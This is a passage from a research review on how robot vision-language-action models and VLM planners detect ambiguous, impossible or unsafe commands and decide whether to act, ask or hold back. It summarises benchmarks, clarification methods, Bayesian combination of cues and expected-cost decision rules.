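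The model in the right-hand column was given no words, so the experiment shows only that the shortcut is available, not that a normally trained model takes it.

### Empty, wrong and negated commands

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) instead removed the words after training, giving five VLAs an empty command and measuring how often each still completed the task.

| Model | Object suite: correct command | Object suite: empty command | Goal suite: correct command | Goal suite: empty command |
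|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed a command when the scene made the task obvious. But SmolVLA, the fifth model, fell from 89.2% to zero on the same suite, and π0.5 also lost most of its success there. It is therefore too strong to say that VLAs in general ignore language. The models rely on words more when the scene leaves the task open. When the scene makes the task obvious, their reliance on words varies greatly from model to model.

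A model can use the words in a command without understanding them. When the command named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original Object task half the time. π0.5 did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials when the command was "do not" followed by the task, compared with 86.7% when it was told to do it. The sample is too small to make anything of the increase, but the negation clearly didn't stop the robot. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of prompt from the models' internal activations with over 99% accuracy, so the models had this information but mostly didn't act on it.

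Wulff and Cangelosi's newer study, from October 2026, partly contradicts the view that these models ignore instructions. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and measured how the changes affected the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly to an empty command and especially to a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left". The action experts reacted much less when the command named an object that wasn't in the scene or used a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple".

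That last result is a problem for handling ambiguity. Swapping "apple" for "fruit" makes a clear command ambiguous in any kitchen that also has a pear, yet such changes barely affect these models' predictions. The study compares those predictions with the original demonstrations, so it shows whether words influence movement, not whether the robot interprets them correctly.

### Training on scenes that allow many tasks

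If one-task scenes cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on scenes that allow many tasks. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboFollow*, where 75 training tasks share only six starting scenes. They measure how open the scenes are with

$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s$$

where $K_s$ is the number of tasks that share scene $s$ and $K$ is the total number of tasks. RoboFollow scores 3.78 bits and LIBERO 0.88. Someone who saw only the scene would face a choice equivalent to about fourteen equally likely tasks in RoboFollow, and about two in LIBERO.

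Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine robot policies on these scenes, seven of them VLAs. They scored intent separately from execution, so a robot that reaches for the right block and drops it still gets credit for understanding. On spatial commands such as "to the left of", π0.5 scored 99.1% on intent in familiar layouts. It scored 16% with an empty command, so it was using the words. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions but kept the same command, its score fell to 45.5%. The older π0's score fell from 98.2% to zero.

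The models seem to have learned each command as a label for a movement from their training. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with commands from its training and 6 of 40 with new commands about the same objects. The trial did not match the two sets of commands for difficulty, so the drop is only a rough measure of the effect of new commands.

Several proposed remedies did little. LangForce, Lian and colleagues' training method for countering the shortcut, rewards actions that could not be predicted from the image alone. In their own tests it raised average success on a simulated benchmark from 55.2% to 66.5%, but in RoboFollow's scene for colour, size and shape, it scored zero on intent when both the layout and the wording changed. A better VLM didn't solve the problem either. The VLM inside π0.5 answered 3 of 20 questions about the scene correctly after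 fine-tuning, while Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 correctly. Yet a VLA built on Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right target far less often than π0.5 when objects had moved.

Training π0.5 on five phrasings of each command instead of one raised its intent score from 41.5% to 53.0% in the test that changed both layout and wording. Training on more varied layouts might help more, but Guo and colleagues didn't try it.

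All these commands were clear. A policy that confuses two clear commands has little chance of noticing that a third fits two objects.

### Commands with a false premise

Holding back should be easier for a robot when a command cannot be carried out. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this in *ConflictVLA-Bench* by changing LIBERO commands so that they contradicted themselves, named a missing object, assumed a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. They ran eight VLAs on each altered command and on the valid original from the same starting position.

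| Model | Success on the valid command | Original task completed despite the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% |

With self-contradictory commands, π0.5 completed the original task 93.8% of the time, almost as often as with valid ones.

OpenVLA's low figure doesn't necessarily show caution. Hou and colleagues examined cases in which a model succeeded with the valid command and failed with the altered one. Averaged by model, the arm still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach towards the original object, and the size of its movements shrank by only 13% to 37%. They call this "Failed Persistence", meaning that the robot keeps pursuing the task but fails to complete it. The failures varied a lot, and some may have been closer to giving up. But a test that records only whether the robot completed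 the forbidden task would count all of them as safe, including those in which the arm knocked something over.

Telling the models to check the premises first and stop if they found a conflict didn't work reliably. OpenVLA completed 5.4 percentage points fewer tasks with false premises, but also 20.2 points fewer valid tasks. For π0-FAST, the reductions were 20.8 and 38.8 points. Other models changed less, or in the opposite direction.

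### Adding a way to ask

Since a basic VLA has no output that means "unclear", one repair is to add one. Darabi and Trivedi (2026) do this in *ProGAL-VLA*. A VLM first turns the command into a short goal such as "grasp green mug". An object detector lists the things in view, and the system compares the goal with each of them, giving object $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights add up to one. Their entropy measures how unclear the match is:

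$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

$H$ is close to zero if one mug takes nearly all the weight, and about 0.69 if two mugs share it equally. When $H$ is above a threshold, the system outputs a "clarify" token instead of moving. When it is below, the part that controls the arm receives only the matched goal, not the original words, so it can't act on a command that the system hasn't tied to an object.

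The system learns to link each goal to an object without anyone labelling the objects by hand. In each demonstration, the software assumes that the object nearest the gripper at the end of each step is the one the goal referred to.

Darabi and Trivedi tested the system on 2,400 simulated commands. They made half of them ambiguous by deleting descriptive words until at least two objects matched the command. Moving in response to an ambiguous command counted as a failure, even if the robot happened to pick the object the user wanted. On clear commands, the robot had to pick the right object without asking.

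ProGAL-VLA asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous commands, against 9% for OpenVLA, the model it builds on. Success on clear commands rose from 74% to 89%, so asking more often did not visibly reduce success there. The comparison somewhat overstates ProGAL-VLA's advantage, because OpenVLA had no mechanism for detecting ambiguity. A fairer comparison is with a version of ProGAL-VLA that lacked the training step linking goals to objects. That version asked on 42% of ambiguous commands and succeeded on 82% of clear ones.

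This approach makes the system more complicated. Detecting and matching objects takes about 70 of the roughly 100 milliseconds in each control step, and if the detector misses the second mug, an ambiguous command will look clear. The tests were in simulation, with a few simple objects per scene. The strict scoring would also penalize a robot for picking up either of two identical blocks when the user didn't mind which. The "clarify" token only signals that a question is needed, so another component would have to write the question and use the answer.

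### Checking movements before making them

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* adds a checker without changing the movement model. The movement model proposes ten possible movements. A second network predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a VLM describes the predicted results in sentences such as "the robot puts the cup in the clean bin". The VLM then scores the descriptions against the command, and conformal prediction determines which ones stay in the set.

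Asked directly for these scores, the VLM was overconfident. The researchers therefore have it list the intentions $\theta$ that the user might have had in giving the command $\mathcal{L}$, and estimate how well each described result $y$ serves each intention:

$$P(y \mid \mathcal{L}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list would include a left-handed and a right-handed user, and both holes would get some probability.

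As in KnowNo, the robot acts if only one movement remains and asks the user a question if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction. The kind of help it requests matters because answering a question takes a few seconds, while taking over the arm takes much more effort.

The calibration also fixes a weakness in KnowNo, which could meet its target by correctly guessing what the user wanted, as it did with the Coke and the top drawer. Here the set must contain every acceptable option, so correctly guessing only the option the user wanted counts as a miss when the command is ambiguous. The researchers calibrated on 80 commands, half of them ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there were two bins.

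In the cup task on a real arm, an earlier checker without calibration raised success by 45 percentage points on clear commands but only 15 on ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and questions raised success on ambiguous commands by another 15 points, and success on clear ones reached 85%. With only 20 trials of each kind, each trial accounts for five percentage points. People intervened in 6% of steps, counting each question as one step, compared with 10% when a person watched the robot and stepped in at will.

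When the VLM was made to reason step by step before scoring, its scores indicated ambiguity almost everywhere, and under some settings the robot asked in nearly every case. The movement model in these experiments received only images, so it was not a VLA, and the VLM alone interpreted the command. The method could in principle be placed in front of a VLA, but its guarantee assumes that the imagined outcomes are accurate.

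### Steering a model towards clarifying

Another approach is to change how a VLM responds without retraining it. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AMBISTEER* with questions about photographs, such as "What is the man holding?" when several men are visible. The study did not use robots, but the same problem arises when a VLM directs a robot.

They collected pairs of answers to the same question, one that acknowledged the ambiguity and one that settled on a single man. Subtracting the model's internal activations for the second answer from those for the first, and averaging over many pairs, gives a direction $v$. While the model writes its answer, the software changes its activations from $h$ to

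$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards asking which man the user means or giving an answer for each one, while a negative $\alpha$ pushes it towards a single direct answer.

Steering alone had little effect. Combined with an instruction to give such answers, it produced them for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones. AmbiSteer adds a small classifier that predicts whether the question is ambiguous and sets the sign of $\alpha$ accordingly. This lowered the rate to 17.0% on clear questions and 73.6% on ambiguous ones. The share of questions the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

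Half the test questions were ambiguous, which is probably a far higher share than a robot would meet. If one command in ten were ambiguous, a robot with these error rates would ask about 7 useful clarifying questions and 15 unnecessary ones per 100 commands. The method is still much more selective than prompting and steering without the classifier.

### Whether newer models have outgrown the problem

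The evidence from VLAs is mixed. In RoboFollow, π0.5 followed commands better than π0, with an average intent score of 55.7% against 48.4%, but in ConflictVLA-Bench it was worse than π0 at abandoning an invalid task. Better motor skills may partly explain this, since a more capable robot completes more of what it starts, including things it shouldn't do. Guo and colleagues note that the later π0.7 reportedly follows instructions better after training on more diverse data with richer context, but it was not among the nine policies they tested. Noticing that a command is unclear is also a different skill from following instructions well.

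The problem may also disappear when a general VLM takes the command and directs the robot's skills, as in the layered design of Gemini Robotics 2. A VLM can at least write a question. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a robot of this kind that first moves to get a better view. If the user's intention is still unclear, it asks a question based on the labels and features it has seen.

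By default, though, VLMs rarely use this ability. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 6,069 instructions paired with images from robotics datasets. Each instruction was ambiguous, impossible or otherwise unfit to carry out, such as "move the wooden block to the edge of the table" when there were several different blocks. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, held back or asked in only 16.5% of cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 39.0%.

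Prompting made a large difference. With the best prompt, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 held back in 93.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 Mini in 88.6%. But every instruction in the set called for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%, and these figures don't measure how often the prompts would make a model hold back on clear commands. The models date from May 2026 or earlier.

Even so, prompting greatly changed the planners' behaviour, whereas telling the VLAs in ConflictVLA-Bench to check the premises had no consistent effect. Acting without asking looks largely like a default that developers can change in the planners, but it is a deeper problem in VLAs, and putting a VLM in charge doesn't remove it entirely. When the VLM inside π0.5 correctly answered questions about a RoboFollow scene, the robot still did the wrong thing in about half of those episodes.

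## Working out the meaning from context

A pointing arm, a habit or a blocked door can suggest which box the speaker means. None of these cues is certain, so the robot needs a way to weigh them against each other.

### Combining a habit with a gesture

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reading $r$ after the robot observes some evidence $e$:

$$P(r \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(e \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

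The prior $P(r)$ is the probability of the reading before the evidence. The likelihood $P(e \mid r)$ is the probability of the evidence if that reading is right. The sum over all the readings makes the results add up to one.

Suppose the speaker meant the books on seven of the last ten occasions, so the robot starts with 0.7 for the books and 0.3 for the glassware. The speaker then points, and the line of the arm passes 5° from the glassware and 30° from the books. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, score a pointing gesture with

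$$P(\text{gesture} \mid r) = \exp\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the pointing direction and the object, and $\sigma$ sets how much imprecision to allow. With $\sigma = 15°$, the calculation is:

| Reading | Prior from habit | Likelihood of the gesture | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 25% |
| Glassware | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.284 | 75% |

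The gesture is about seven times as probable if the speaker means the glassware as it is if they mean the books, which outweighs the habit. If the boxes stood closer together and the arm passed 20° from the books, the two readings would be almost equally probable. The robot should then be less sure than it was before the speaker pointed.

Multiplying cues in this way assumes that they are independent of each other under any given interpretation of the command. If the software counted the same gesture twice, once from the arm and once from the head turning with it, the probability of the glassware being the intended object would rise to 95% without any new information. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such overlaps, including the one between pointing and saying "that".

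### How far to trust a gesture

People point imprecisely. In images of people pointing at objects, He and colleagues found that the line from eye to wrist missed the target by 24.4° on average and the line from shoulder to wrist by 17.0°. Averaging several lines cut the error to 14.4°, which is still a miss of half a metre when the object is two metres away. Gaze is a weaker cue, because people also look at the robot, at each other and at where they are about to walk.

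The words of a command can make up for imprecise pointing. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to score how well each visible object fits the command, then combines each score with the likelihood of the gesture. On 100 real scenes, the system chose the right target 83% of the time, compared with 51% without the VLM's scores and 46% without the pointing. In one trial, a user told a robot holding a cup where to put it. The floor and the area around a trash can scored highest on pointing alone, and a table scored highest with the VLM. Combining the two scores led the robot to choose a spot on the table. In another trial, the two likeliest bottles had combined scores of 0.54 and 0.41, so the robot asked for clarification.

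The VLM's scores in this system are not calibrated, and Lu and colleagues assume the scores will not badly distort the evidence from pointing. A wrong cue can do a lot of damage. A study by He and colleagues measured this damage with a simulated robot that searched for an object in five grid environments.

| Cues given to the robot | Searches that found the object |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Correct gesture | 62% |
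| Correct description | 71% |
| Both correct | 89% |
| Wrong gesture | 17% |
| Wrong description | 9% |
| Gesture and description in conflict | 2% |

A wrong cue was much worse than no cue. The method sets a minimum language score so that a poor match makes an object less probable without excluding it, but this clearly didn't prevent the problem here. A conflict between words and gesture is a sign that something has gone wrong, and a robot could respond by asking instead of averaging the two.

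### What the robot sees, remembers and has heard

A robot can use what it sees to rule out some interpretations of a command, as when only one box blocks the door. Knowledge of hazards can rule out others, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave. But the robot is misled when it treats the objects in view as the only ones present. If it sees one box, it will treat "the box" as unambiguous, even if there is another behind the door.

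Memory lets a robot take into account objects it cannot currently see. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let a humanoid robot explore an unfamiliar kitchen and store images of it. A general-purpose VLM, GPT Astra, then directed ready-made skills for walking, grasping, placing and opening drawers. A person told the robot they had forgotten their medicine and asked it to fetch the medicine and throw out "the bad carton". The medicine was out of sight, so the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer. It took out the medicine, handed it over and then disposed of the carton.

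This demonstration shows that the approach can work, but not how often. The images supplied the location, which the speaker had left out. They would not show whose medicine it was if two people shared the drawer, or whether someone had moved it since the robot explored.

Other requests, like the one for the vase from Anna, depend on events the robot never witnessed. When a user asked the planner in *OntoPlan* to put the coffee cups back where they had been before the guests came, it had to ask where that was.

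Earlier conversation and behaviour can fill some of these gaps. *PARAssist* (2026) describes one system that drew on remembered conversations to supply a user's preferences, and another that inferred what a person wanted tidied from the objects they had just handled. If the speaker has been talking about the glassware, "the box" more likely means the box of glassware, unless they have changed the subject. A prior based on someone's habits is least reliable when they want something unusual, which may be precisely why they gave an explicit order.

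### What the person is trying to do

Knowing the person's goal can settle which object they mean, where and how many. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers the goal from words and actions together. Its main test was a grid puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems. Locked doors often block the way, each door needs a key of the same colour, and an assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. In one puzzle, the player asks for the red key, but there are three red keys.

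CLIPS assumes that the player has a plan for both of them, acts on it and sometimes says part of it aloud. In simplified form, it scores each goal $g$ and joint plan $\pi$ by

$$P(g, \pi \mid a, u) \propto P(g)\,P(\pi \mid g) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the puzzle at step $t$, $a_t$ the player's move and $u_t$ whatever the player says. A plan gains probability if the player's moves are an efficient way to carry it out. It also gains if someone with that plan would plausibly say those words, which a language model estimates. With the three red keys, CLIPS infers that the player is heading for the yellow gem and picks up the key that opens the way to it.

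The product leaves out the assistant's own moves so that an assistant that has not yet moved cannot treat its own inaction as evidence that the player needs no help.

The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals still possible, so it doesn't have to settle on one. Asked to unlock a red door when there were two, it chose the door that led to both gems the player might want.

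Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles and on 25 tasks in a simulated home. In one household task, a person sets out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each. The table shows the average probability each method gave to the true goal, and its precision, which is the share of the help it chose that was the best available.

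| Method | Puzzles: true goal | Puzzles: precision | Home: true goal | Home: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal reading of the words | – | 58–65% | – | 64% |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |

The 100 human participants saw the same puzzles, and CLIPS's inferences about the goal correlated closely with theirs (0.93). Even so, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of only 0.63 to 0.74, partly because some scenes were compatible with several goals.

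The tests suited CLIPS. The method compares every goal on a short list, which would not be practical in a real home, and the true goal was always on the list. The simulated player also pursued its goal much like the model of human behavior built into CLIPS. A real person who leaves to answer the phone produces misleading evidence about their goal.

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates possible goals instead of choosing from a fixed list, and rescores them as the person talks and works. In 967 simulated cooking sessions without questions, the right dish was among the top three guesses 98% of the time, but it was the first guess only 57.5% of the time. The last wrong guess came, on average, 60% of the way through the session. When the robot could ask questions, it asked about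 two per session. Its first guess was then right at least 75% of the time, and the wrong guesses stopped within the first 7% of the session. Watching the person narrowed the options quickly, but the robot often needed to ask a question to choose among the last few.

A robot can also act in ways that make the person's next action more informative. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) presents a method for finding points in a shared task at which people with different goals would act differently. In the room with the two boxes, the robot might clear a chair in the way of both and see which box the speaker reaches for. The method assumes that the person's goal stays the same throughout.

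### When to look and when to ask

A robot can sometimes resolve an ambiguous command by looking around. If the speaker wants "the box marked kitchen" and there are two boxes with their labels facing the wall, the robot should move and read them. If both labels fit the command, another viewpoint won't help, because the robot still doesn't know which box the speaker means. It then has to ask, unless a gesture, a habit or the speaker's goal favours one of them.

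*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* tests this distinction with a robot arm that carries a camera near its gripper. After each view, a VLM chooses whether to take another view, ask the user or commit to an object. The experiment used nine tabletop scenes, with one trial per method, and compared this approach with three that kept the camera still. The first picked an object without asking, the second asked about one candidate at a time, and the third asked the user to choose among descriptions of the candidates.

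| What was missing | Moves the camera, can ask | Asks about one candidate | Asks among candidates | Picks without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of an object in view (5 scenes) | 5 right, 0 questions | 5 right, 5 questions | 5 right, 5 questions | 2 right |
| The user's preference (2 scenes) | 2 right, 2 questions | 2 right, 3 questions | 2 right, 2 questions | 0 right |
| The object itself, out of view (2 scenes) | 2 right, 1 question | 0 right, 1 question | 0 right, 1 question | 0 right |

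When the object was in view, looking and asking were equally accurate. Looking spared the user a question, but telling apart two volumes of the same book took 16 new views, so which method takes less effort depends on the case. When the object was out of view, asking failed because the robot could only offer the boxes it had already seen.

Moving the camera before asking also led to better questions. In one scene with three boxes of medicine, a robot with a fixed camera asked whether the user meant the object on the right with a colourful pattern. The robot that had moved its camera could name all three medicines. The user replied that they wanted something for stomach and intestinal problems. This arguably still fitted two of the boxes, a probiotic and a digestive aid, but the case counted as resolved in the experiment.

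The VLM didn't always separate the two kinds of missing information. In another scene, it recognised that the requested medicine was not in view but still asked the user to choose between the two visible boxes. It continued searching only after the user repeated the request. The experiment illustrates the distinction well, but with only one trial per scene, it doesn't show how often a robot would make that distinction correctly.

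Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, extend active looking from a tabletop to whole rooms and an outdoor site. Their system, CLUE, is unrelated to the ambiguity detector of the same name that reads attention maps. A language model keeps a written record of what the robot has confirmed, suspects, has ruled out and still needs to find out. It searches a map that the robot builds as it moves, then sends it to inspect each candidate. Told to find the barrel with hazardous content, a four-legged Spot robot rejected one false match, pulled the tarpaulins off two barrels and read the signs underneath.

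CLUE completed 13 of 15 real tasks. The robot completed 14 when given step-by-step instructions, and 3 with a planner that accepted the first match on the map. Checking took time, so CLUE's tasks lasted 223 seconds on average, compared with 115 for the planner that didn't check. On nine of the tasks, Ravichandran and colleagues also tried a system that describes everything during a first tour and answers from those descriptions. It completed two, while CLUE completed seven, partly because descriptions written without knowing the task left out details that mattered.

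In one of its failures, CLUE misinterpreted a request for something for carrying a robot outside and suggested a packing box instead of a cart. It couldn't check what the user meant because it has no action for asking the user.

*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE, a system for requests that state a need without naming an object, such as "I'm thirsty" or "I want to crack walnuts". GPT-5 first infers what kind of object would meet the need, and object detectors find candidates in the camera image. A faster component then compares new images with a library of earlier cases nearly ten times a second, so the robot can keep track of the object as it moves. If nothing suitable is in view, AIDE picks a place to search, such as the fridge for a cold drink.

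AIDE planned correctly in 83% of cases with computer-generated images and 88% with real photographs, compared with 49% and 54% for the best of the other methods. Its success rate fell to about 65% when the object was not detectable in the image. In a real-world trial, a wheeled robot completed all six requests, though two of them only required it to locate the object. But GPT-5 wrote the test instructions, so no speaker had a particular drink in mind. The results show that AIDE can find a suitable object, which is easier than finding the specific one a person wants.

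### Hidden mistakes and announced readings

When a robot infers what a command means without asking, it spares the person an interruption but also hides its uncertainty. In the pointing example, the speaker would not know that the robot had a one in four chance of being wrong. The robot may not detect its mistake either. Xu and colleagues found that AIDE's own check detected only 57% to 64% of its failures.

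In the three real cooking trials by Ghose and colleagues, participants marked the robot's wrong actions at the end. One participant had asked for "something quick" and was making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were there. The mistake did little harm in a kitchen with mock ingredients and a blender without blades, but a robot that handed over the wrong medicine could do a great deal of harm.

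A simple remedy is for the robot to announce its interpretation and pause before acting: "I'm taking the glassware to the shelf." This takes less effort from the speaker than a question, because the speaker has to respond only if the robot is wrong. The announcement has to include the detail on which the possible interpretations differ. The speaker couldn't tell from "I'm moving the box" which one the robot had chosen.

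The robot can also show what it means. *ProjecTA* (2026) studied a tour-guide robot with a projector, and some of its 24 participants found the robot's pointing ambiguous on its own. One said that in cluttered surroundings, a halo projected on an object and a brief pointing movement together made it clear which object the robot meant. Several wanted the robot to say more beforehand about what it was going to show. This is only indirect evidence for having robots announce how they have interpreted a command, because this robot was explaining exhibits and the study did not test whether people would notice a misunderstanding.

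A robot that announces its choice also has to treat silence as agreement. The speaker may have left the room or failed to hear over the extractor fan, and a person who trusts the robot may not be listening closely. When a mistake would be serious, as with medicine, the robot should wait for a "yes", which turns the announcement into a question. For a box of books, it can start moving and hold its gripper above the box for a moment, so that the speaker can see which one it has chosen and has time to object.

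## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

Suppose a robot has weighed the habit, the gesture and the scene, and is 75% sure that the speaker means the box of glassware. Whether it should act depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on that probability. A one in four chance of error is tolerable if a mistake means carrying a box back, but not if it means broken glass. The robot also has to consider how much time and effort a question would take and how likely the answer is to help.

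Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put these considerations into one formula. They studied a robot arm that has just failed at a task and has to work out why before it tries again, for instance because the object was too heavy for its grip. The robot can either act on its best guess or ask a person first. The same formula applies when the guess is about what a command means, although they did not study unclear commands.

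### The expected-cost rule

The formula measures every cost in units of one attempt. A right action costs $C_r = 1$. A wrong action costs a further $C_w = 10$, because someone has to undo it and start over. A question costs $C_a = 3$ for the interruption. The person's answer is right with probability $q_c = 0.80$, useless with probability $q_v = 0.15$ and wrong with probability $q_w = 0.05$. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own guess. If $p$ is the probability that this guess is right, the expected costs are

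$$E_{\text{act}} = p\,C_r + (1-p)(C_w + C_r) = 11 - 10p$$

$$E_{\text{ask}} = C_a + q_c C_r + q_v E_{\text{act}} + q_w (C_w + C_r) = 6 - 1.5p$$

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when $5 = 8.5p$, so the robot should act only if its confidence $p$ is above about 0.59. A robot that is 40% sure should ask, because the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it should act, because acting has an expected loss of 3.0, compared with 4.8 for asking.

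Because the three answer probabilities add up to one, the threshold simplifies to

$$p^\star = \frac{q_c - C_a / C_w}{q_c + q_w}$$

The cost of a right action cancels out, so the threshold depends on the cost of a question relative to the extra cost of a mistake. If a question costs 1 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 0.82. If it costs 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

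However serious a mistake would be, the formula's threshold cannot exceed 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. The person's definite answers are right about 94% of the time, so a robot that is already surer than that would do worse by simply following the answer.

### The two boxes at low and high stakes

The robot can also leave both boxes where they are. Suppose this carries a penalty of 8, because the speaker still has to get the box moved, and that the robot is 50% sure which box the speaker means. The table compares a mistake with an extra penalty of 10, such as carrying the wrong box to the next room, with one that has an extra penalty of 100 because something valuable breaks. These penalties are illustrative.

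| Response | Extra cost of a mistake: 10 | Extra cost of a mistake: 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 6 | 51 |
| Ask, and guess after a useless answer | 5.25 | 16.5 |
| Ask, and leave the boxes after a useless answer | 5.55 | 10.05 |
| Leave both boxes | 8 | 8 |

When the stakes are low, the robot should ask, although guessing is only slightly worse. When they are high, it should leave the boxes alone. If it didn't have that option, the more serious consequences of a mistake would raise the confidence it needs to act from 59% to about 91%, and a robot that was 50% sure would ask.

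At high stakes, asking is worse than holding back mainly because 5% of answers are wrong. Those answers add 5.05 to the expected cost, more than the interruption does. If clearer wording cut wrong answers to 1% and raised right ones to 84%, asking would have an expected cost of 6.05 and become the best choice. Whether a question is worthwhile also depends on the default. Asking would become the best choice if the cost of leaving the boxes were more than about 10.4, for instance because they were blocking a door that someone needed.

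The table treats both possible mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose that wrongly taking the books adds a loss of 10, wrongly taking the glassware adds a loss of 100, and the robot is 70% sure that the speaker means the glassware. The expected loss is 31 for taking the glassware and 8 for taking the books. If the robot had to act without asking, it should take the books, even though that reading is less probable. A robot that only compares its top probability with a threshold would not account for the difference in losses.

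### Separate costs for unclear, impossible and unsafe commands

A robot may also be unsure whether it should carry out a command at all. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives each combination of response and type of command its own cost:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe command is risky because the robot may carry it out if the person insists. The system estimates the probability of each type of command, calculates the expected loss of each response and chooses the response with the lowest. If a command could only be clear or ambiguous, the robot acts when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6. If the command could only be clear or unsafe, that probability has to exceed 18/19, or about 95%.

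The system asks a language model ten times to classify the command, and once for graded scores of its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to household commands then combines the votes and scores to produce the probabilities. The scores matter because the ten votes are often unanimous. With votes alone, every command unanimously classified as "clear" gets the same probability, and if that probability is below the threshold, the robot never acts. This happened with two of the six model configurations that Derner tested.

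On household commands, the full system's average penalty was 0.28 per command, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties and a planner with no such check. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe commands in the tests. Derner then tested the unchanged system on commands to a factory robot and a mobile robot, where its penalty was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. The tests used three small models and text descriptions only, and each decision took 11 model calls instead of one.

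### Whether models weigh the costs themselves

Instead of calculating the best choice, a developer might tell a model how bad each outcome would be and let it decide. Pathak and Krishna tested this with six open vision-language models of 7 to 16 billion parameters. They made a simulated robot arm fail in known ways, showed each model eight images of each attempt, and asked it to choose the cause from a list that included "cannot be determined".

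Some models refused to name a cause in nearly every case, but this often depended on the order of the options rather than on caution. When the researchers put the refusal option last, Qwen2.5-VL refused to diagnose any of the failed grasps. When they put it first, the model refused only 3% to 6% of the time, and in 33 of 35 cases it picked the second option. The refusal rate fell sharply in three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers tested this way. NVIDIA's two Cosmos models were the consistent exceptions on failed grasps, which they kept refusing to diagnose wherever the option appeared.

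The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Qwen2.5-VL's was 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and Cosmos-Reason2's was 100, even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined.

Pathak and Krishna then told the models the penalties and let them either act or ask, with the penalty for asking set at 1, 3, 6 or 10. The models diagnosed only about a third of failed grasps correctly, so they should have asked when that penalty was below about 5.3 and acted when it was higher, but none of them did. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked. Llama asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty for asking was low. Cosmos-Reason2 asked 89% of the time when told the penalties. When told the decision rule, it asked only 11% of the time, because it applied the rule to its own confidence, which was always 100.

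Asking helped the four models with enough data, raising their share of correct diagnoses to between 70% and 81%, close to the 80% reliability of the scripted person who answered. But these answers used the same words as the list of options. When the scripted person implied the cause instead, with remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. The other two models' accuracy fell much less.

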